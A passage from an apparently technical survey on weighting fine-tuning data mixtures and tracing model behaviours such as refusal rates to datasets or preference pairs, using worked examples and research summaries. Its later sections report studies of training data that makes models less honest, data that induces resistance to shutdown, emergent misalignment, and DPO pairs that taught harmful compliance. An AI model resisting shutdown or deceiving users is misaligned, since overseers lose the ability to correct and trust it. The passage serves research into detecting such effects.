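The fit also requires that the 660,000 tokens of general data in the baseline trial be worth no more than the same number of medical tokens. Together, these conditions limit $x$ to 37% of 660,000, or about 243,000 tokens, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which would make the general weight at most 2.4%. Li and colleagues may instead have fitted separate curves to the medical loss, one as the amount of general data varied and one as the amount of medical data varied, then balanced the two. The weight would then compare these curves and would not measure how well general data substitutes for medical data.

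### What the weight measures under each method

The discussion so far covers weights that minimize a predicted loss or maximize a predicted score. Other methods calculate weights from different quantities, so a 40% weight can mean quite different things depending on the method.

| Method | What a large weight indicates | What else can make it large |
|---|---|---|
| Performance models (RegMix, Olmix) | The mixtures with the best predicted results contain a lot of this dataset | A penalty or sampling rule that favours the original proportions |
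| Scaling laws (Li and colleagues) | More of this dataset still lowers its predicted loss after many tokens | Repeated examples that the law counts as new |
| Regression coefficients converted to weights (LinMix, CausalMix) | The dataset has a high estimated return | A high limit on its share, or the assumed shape of the returns |
| Merged single-dataset models | Moving the parameters towards this dataset's expert improves the score | Differences in curvature that merging ignores |
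| Averaged predictions (MixMin) | This dataset's expert predicts target answers that the other experts miss | Similar questions, if the experts also train on prompts |
| Pairwise similarity (TaskPGM) | The dataset resembles many others in the pool | Many near-copies of the same task in the pool |
| Gradient methods (DoGE, FastMix, ScaleBiO) | Training on this dataset lowers the validation loss | Long answers, large gradients, or weights that collapse onto one source |
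| Bandits and reinforcement learning (DynamixSFT, Mixture-of-Skills) | Recent training on this dataset earned a high reward | A large original share, or repeated forgetting and relearning |
| Minimax training (DoReMi, AutoMixAlign) | The model lags behind a reference model on this dataset | A reference model that trained for longer or memorized its data |

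## Attributing behaviours to datasets with a fitted performance model

To find out how a dataset affects a model's behaviour, a team can use its trial runs instead of the learned mixture weights. Each run trained a model on a known mixture. If the team saved those models, it can measure any behaviour, such as how often they refuse requests, how long their answers are, or how much of their code works. It can then fit a performance model for each behaviour and use it to predict how that behaviour would change with less of a given dataset.

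Attributing another behaviour to datasets requires new tests but no new training. For 17 datasets, Ai2's rule gives 54 runs, and the same runs can be used to study refusals, answer length and code accuracy. Anyone with copies of the 512 proxy models that Tang and colleagues trained could also investigate new questions about the same five skills. The tests need to be precise. If a model refuses 21% of the time, one answer to each of 500 prompts gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, excluding variation between training runs.

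### Why only differences between coefficients matter

The simplest performance model for a behaviour is linear:

$$f(w) = c + \sum_i b_i w_i.$$

Because the weights sum to one, adding 5 to every $b_i$ and subtracting 5 from $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. More runs can't distinguish the two versions, so a coefficient of 20 can't be interpreted by itself. The difference between two coefficients is the same in both versions and gives the effect of moving weight from one dataset to the other. Siboni and Rostami subtract the average coefficient from each one, which compares every dataset with the average dataset and gives the same result whatever constant is added to the coefficients.

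Another convention sets $c$ to zero. Each linear coefficient is then the fitted result for a mixture of one ingredient alone, according to the documentation of the statistics program JMP (2018). For example, a coefficient of 80 for safety data would mean that a model trained only on safety data is predicted to refuse 80% of the time. This prediction is usually an extrapolation, because few trial runs come close to using a single dataset.

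### Removing one dataset from the mixture

Suppose a team trains on 50% maths, 40% chat and 10% safety data, and measures the refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts. The fitted coefficients are 10, 20 and 80, with $c=0$, so the predicted refusal rate is $5+8+8=21\%$. The table shows the predictions when the team removes a dataset without changing the length of the run.

| Change | Maths | Chat | Safety | Predicted refusal rate |
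|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% | 21% |
| Remove safety, rescale the others | 56% | 44% | 0% | 14.4% |
| Remove maths, rescale the others | 0% | 80% | 20% | 32% |
| Remove maths, give its share to chat | 0% | 90% | 10% | 26% |
| Remove maths, give its share to safety | 0% | 40% | 60% | 56% |

Removing maths raises refusals by 11 points, a larger effect than removing safety. This doesn't show that maths data keeps the model from refusing, because rescaling the remaining weights doubles the share of safety data. The weight that moves from maths to safety accounts for 7 of the 11 points, and the weight that moves to chat accounts for the other 4. If chat data takes the whole maths share, refusals rise by only 5 points.

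With rescaling, removing dataset $i$ changes the prediction by

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}\,\big(f(w)-b_i\big).$$

For safety this is $\tfrac19(21-80)=-6.6$ points, and for maths it is $1\times(21-10)=+11$ points. Removing maths has the larger effect, even though the safety coefficient is much further from the mixture's current rate, because maths has so much weight that removing it greatly increases the other datasets' shares.

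Statisticians who study blends have long dealt with this problem. According to JMP, the coefficients of the usual mixture model do not easily show the effect of each ingredient. JMP offers a version that measures effects from a reference mixture along the Cox direction, in which one share changes while the others keep their ratios. An attribution therefore has to specify both the starting mixture and what replaces the removed data.

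### Fixed steps or fixed data

The team also has to specify how long the new run lasts. It can train for the same number of steps, using more of the remaining datasets, or pass over the remaining data as before and finish sooner. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (Isonuma and Titov, 2024) compared these choices on a model with 125 million parameters and eight pretraining datasets. The largest dataset held 96,000 of the 320,000 examples, and the smallest ones held 16,000 each. Under the second choice, removing the largest dataset shortens training by 30%, and removing one of the smallest shortens it by 5%.

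Large datasets appeared more influential with fixed data, partly because the model trained less without them. Training every model for the same number of steps avoided this. Isonuma and Titov prefer that comparison because developers usually want to know which datasets to use with a given amount of compute. The fixed-data comparison instead shows what would have happened if the team had never collected the dataset and had changed nothing else.

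In the refusal example, suppose the original run lasts 100 million tokens. Without the maths data, the model trains on 20 million safety tokens if the number of steps is fixed, but still only 10 million if the data is fixed. Safety makes up 20% of the mixture either way, so a function of the weights alone predicts 32% for both. To predict the fixed-data result, the function must take token counts as inputs, as a scaling law does.

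Fixing the number of steps also has a drawback, because the model repeats the remaining datasets more often. In the *mSFT* experiments, excluding even a small part of the mixture moved the best stopping point for the remaining tasks, by different amounts for different tasks. A comparison at a single step can therefore confuse the effect of the data with the effect of stopping too early or too late, so testing several checkpoints from each run is safer. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) uses no example twice in its leave-one-out pretraining runs, and samples all datasets equally so that the largest can't dominate. In those runs, a collection of code improved maths as well as coding.

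### When two removals do not add up

With rescaling, the effect of removing two datasets is not the sum of their separate effects, even when the datasets don't interact. In the example, removing maths adds 11 points and removing safety subtracts 6.6, so the separate effects sum to a gain of 4.4 points. But removing both leaves only chat data, with a predicted rate of 20%, one point below the original.

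Giving the removed share to the same dataset every time solves this. If the share always goes to chat, removing maths adds 5 points, removing safety subtracts 6, and removing both subtracts 1. Any departure from the sum of the separate effects is then a real interaction or noise. For example, if two safety sets can replace each other, removing either one might lower the refusal rate by 1 point, while removing both lowers it by 7.

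To measure the interaction between two datasets directly, a team needs four mixtures: the original, one without the first dataset, one without the second, and one without both. If individual runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the team trains $n$ models on each mixture, the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt n$, compared with $\sqrt2\,\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the effect of removing one dataset. Measuring the interaction as precisely as a single removal therefore takes four times as many runs in total. The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 1 point and that the team wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level.

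| True size of the effect | Runs for one removal | Runs for one interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2 | 8 |
| 2 points | 8 | 32 |
| 1 point | 32 | 128 |

Seventeen datasets form 136 pairs, so testing each pair this way is impractical. A fitted function can use every run to estimate every interaction, but it has to assume what form the interactions take. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) tests how many results such functions need to find three-way interactions between groups of data. Twelve groups form 220 possible triples. With 160 results, a regression with a separate term for every triple had an average precision of 0.36 and 0.28 in two repeats, where 1 would mean ranking all the true triples first. A tensor train, which is a more compact function, reached 0.78 and 0.75, but the regression did better with 48 or 64 results.

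In a larger test with 24 groups, the tensor train predicted the effects of joint removals best among ten types of function after 1,024 results. If each result took 28 GPU-hours, the average in the ADMIRE-BayesOpt experiments, all of them would take nearly 29,000 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning teams will mostly have to settle for testing a few pairs they have reason to suspect.

Interactions between datasets can help explain behaviour even when they don't help to choose a mixture. Siboni and Rostami found that pairwise terms improved predictions for held-out mixtures in both of their neuroscience experiments. Using those terms to choose mixtures raised the accuracy gain from 5.0 to 5.4 points on one model but lowered it from 5.8 to 4.9 on the other.

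*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) looks for interactions between datasets of harmful advice and code. It compares the change in a model trained on several domains with the sum of the changes in models trained on one domain each, giving every domain the same budget as in the mixture. With four domains, the combined change was larger than the sum. Among the pairs, financial and sports data reinforced each other, but the two pairs that included code showed no interaction. A control mixture of harmless data moved the measurement nearly as far as the harmful mixture did, so most of the change cannot be attributed to harmful content.

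### Leave-one-out runs on seven instruction datasets

In *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report*, Huber, Chang and colleagues (2025) used leave-one-dataset-out runs to adjust the fine-tuning mixture for a 1-billion-parameter model meant for phones. In the first stage of instruction tuning, they trained the model on seven datasets roughly in proportion to their size. Flan and a maths set from the Nemotron collection supplied 72% of the 7.64 million examples. For the second stage, they left out each dataset in turn and tested the resulting models on several abilities.

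Leaving out Tülu 3 or Nemotron's science set reduced performance the most, although they made up only 12% and 6% of the examples. The two largest datasets mattered less, so ranking datasets by size would have given the wrong order of importance. Huber and colleagues changed the second-stage mixture based on these results.

The effects appear in a radar chart, without numerical values or repeated runs, so it is hard to judge how large or certain the differences are. The model had also trained on all seven datasets before the comparison began, so the results show the value of continuing to train on each one. A dataset that the model had already learned thoroughly could seem unimportant even if the first stage of training had depended on it.

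*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test that adds a dataset instead of removing one. The model's developers trained small models on a mixture of half existing data and half a new source, partly to spot unwanted interactions early. In the refusal example, adding safety data this way would raise the predicted rate from 21% to 50.5%, a change that even one run could detect. But the test wouldn't show what the same data does at 10% of the mixture unless the effect is linear.

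### Tracing a harmful behaviour to preference pairs

All these methods treat a dataset as a single unit. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, instead ranked the 378,341 individual preference pairs that Ai2 used for DPO on OLMo 2. They were investigating a fault in the 7-billion-parameter model, which normally refused harmful requests. When a harmful request also contained a harmless instruction such as a word limit, the model almost never complied before DPO but complied 7.6% of the time afterwards.

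Their method uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading text. Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation at one layer over answer $y$ to prompt $x$, using the model from before DPO. For 150 prompts that triggered the fault, they subtracted the activation for a harmless answer from that for a harmful one, and averaged the differences to get a probe $v$. The score of a preference pair is

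$$\cos\big(v,\; a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)\big).$$

A high score means that preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ pushes the model toward the fault. In many of the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it.

Xiao and Aranguri then removed the top pairs, or switched which answer was preferred, and ran DPO again. They compared the probe with a gradient-based method and with a language model that judged how toxic the answers were. The table shows how often the retrained models complied.

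| Ranking method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 30,000 | Price of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% | none |
| Gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | $320 |
| Language-model judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | $500 |
| Probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% | $30 |

This is strong evidence that the selected pairs caused much of the fault, because removing under 1% of the data halved the rate with two of the methods, while removing random pairs did not. It is less clear which method is best. The probe was the worst of the three when only 3,000 pairs were removed and the best at 30,000. The published intervals are about half a point or less either way, but they account only for the choice of test prompts. The three models trained after removing random pairs differ by up to 1.5 points, so the probe's 0.7-point lead over the judge at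 30,000 could come from variation between training runs.

Even switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate to 5.0%, so part of the effect of switching did not depend on finding the right pairs. Switching also cut accuracy on school maths problems from 72.5% to between 68% and 69.4% with every ranking method, including random, while removing pairs left accuracy roughly unchanged.

The prices in the table cover only the ranking. To find the 150 prompts for the probe, Xiao and Aranguri generated 3.2 million answers to 8,000 candidate prompts. The gradient method uses the same 150 prompts, but the judge doesn't use them, so the probe's price advantage over the judge is smaller than the table shows.

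The answers in the preference data came from 20 language models, so Xiao and Aranguri could also treat each model as a source. They removed every pair with an answer from the four models whose preferred answers the probe had flagged most often, and the rate fell to 2.3%. Using a variant of the probe, which gave a slightly different four, lowered it to 1.2%, the lowest rate of all. But the original probe's four models had written over a quarter of all the preferred answers, and less than 2% of any one model's answers were among the top 3,000 pairs. The published comparison doesn't include a run with four randomly chosen models removed, so it doesn't show how much of the fall came from the choice of models.

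### What each kind of method can find

Example-level methods can find a few thousand bad pairs inside a useful dataset. A performance model could show only that the source raises the rate of harmful answers, and dropping the whole source would also discard its good pairs.

A probe takes less compute than a full influence estimate because it leaves out most of the calculation. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) derive the probe from an influence function, which applies the inverse-Hessian formula from full bilevel optimization to single training examples. They replace the Hessian and the remaining matrix of derivatives with the identity, which leaves roughly the overlap between the probe and the change in activations that the example encourages. On 1,000 examples, full influence functions took 1,161 seconds and the simplest probe took 57 seconds. The derivation gives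 no reason why the discarded terms should be unimportant, so the evidence for probes comes from retraining. Removing the highest-scoring examples from datasets that were half harmful reduced the bad behaviour.

Adding up example scores to judge a whole dataset is riskier. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the summed estimates correlated well with the true effects of removing groups, but could be badly wrong in size. They also showed that the correlation need not hold in general. Such sums may rank datasets correctly, but they can't be trusted to predict the size of an effect, such as a 6.6-point fall in refusals.

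Chen, Golubovic and colleagues build on a method that differentiates through the whole of training. It needs one extra pass per behaviour, which takes compute comparable to training, and then predicts the effect of every possible removal. For three behaviours, that is far less compute than 54 runs. But like other gradient methods, it needs a differentiable substitute for the refusal rate, and its linear estimate may not hold when a whole dataset is removed.

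UnTrac, Isonuma and Titov's dataset-level shortcut, reverses training on one dataset and measures how the finished model changes. With eight pretraining datasets of equal size, its estimates correlated with full retraining at 0.42 for toxic text, 0.74 for gender bias and 0.31 for false answers. Five gradient-based methods ranged from −0.12 to 0.21 on toxic text, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards UnTrac because Isonuma and Titov chose its settings on the toxicity test. In a fine-tuning experiment, the older methods tended to overrate a dataset that shared only its answer format with the test, or to underrate the related tasks.

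### Side effects that a dataset's label does not suggest

Some datasets have effects with no obvious connection to their topic, so a team may not suspect them as readily as it would suspect safety data when a model refuses too much. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that a business-skills dataset used in training had made the model less honest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt et al., 2026) cites this case as a reason to study such data systematically.

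Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but change an unrelated behaviour in models trained on them. The datasets cover eight behaviours. One dataset consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies. They found the datasets using a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested.

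People could rarely predict these effects by reading the data. ML researchers chose a behaviour that the dataset caused in 63% of trials, while guessing would have scored 50% because most of the datasets affect several of the eight behaviours. A frontier language model scored 86%, but it named the behaviour the dataset was built to cause in only 57% of trials. Much of its remaining success came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets cause.

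Reading the examples, or asking a judge to rate their toxicity, could therefore miss the cause. Gradients may do better. One of the search methods rewarded each generated example for how much its gradient would increase the target behaviour, and the resulting datasets had the intended effects. But Ye and colleagues did not test whether gradients could find such examples inside a large mixture.

A performance model estimates an effect for every dataset, so nobody has to guess which one is responsible, but someone still has to measure the right behaviour. Tests using only plain harmful requests, for instance, would have missed the fault in OLMo 2. Xiao and Aranguri found it by comparing answers from before and after DPO and grouping the changes by the training pairs they resembled. The same search showed that DPO had made the model use about six times as much bold text and give longer replies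 to greetings. A developer could use a search like this to decide what to measure, a performance model to find the responsible dataset, and example scores to find the responsible rows.

### Checking an attribution by retraining

A team should first test the fitted function on mixtures left out of the fitting, including ones that make the kind of change the attribution is about. Random mixtures seldom give a dataset exactly zero weight, so a function that predicts well between 5% and 20% safety data may still be wrong at 0%. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues score attributions by the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes. This is useful for ordering datasets, but the correlation would be perfect even if every predicted change were half its true size. The team should therefore also report the errors in points and compare them with the errors from always predicting the average.

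The next check is to retrain the full-size model without the suspected dataset. For the refusal example, the following runs would be enough to test the main claim.

| Mixture, with the same number of steps | Predicted refusal rate | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | The starting point and the noise between runs |
| No safety data, others rescaled | 14.4% | The predicted effect |
| No safety data, its share to chat | 15% | Whether the replacement matters |
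| A random 10% of all examples removed | 21% | Whether removing any data has the same effect |

With three seeds for each mixture, this takes 12 runs. If the refusal rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a true fall of 6.6 points would be easy to detect. The same runs could not distinguish 14.4% from 15%, so they could only rule out a large effect of the replacement.

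Retraining one model is also not enough to rule out a dataset as the cause of a behaviour. Ye and colleagues found that some of their datasets did not reproduce the original side effect when the fine-tuning was repeated.
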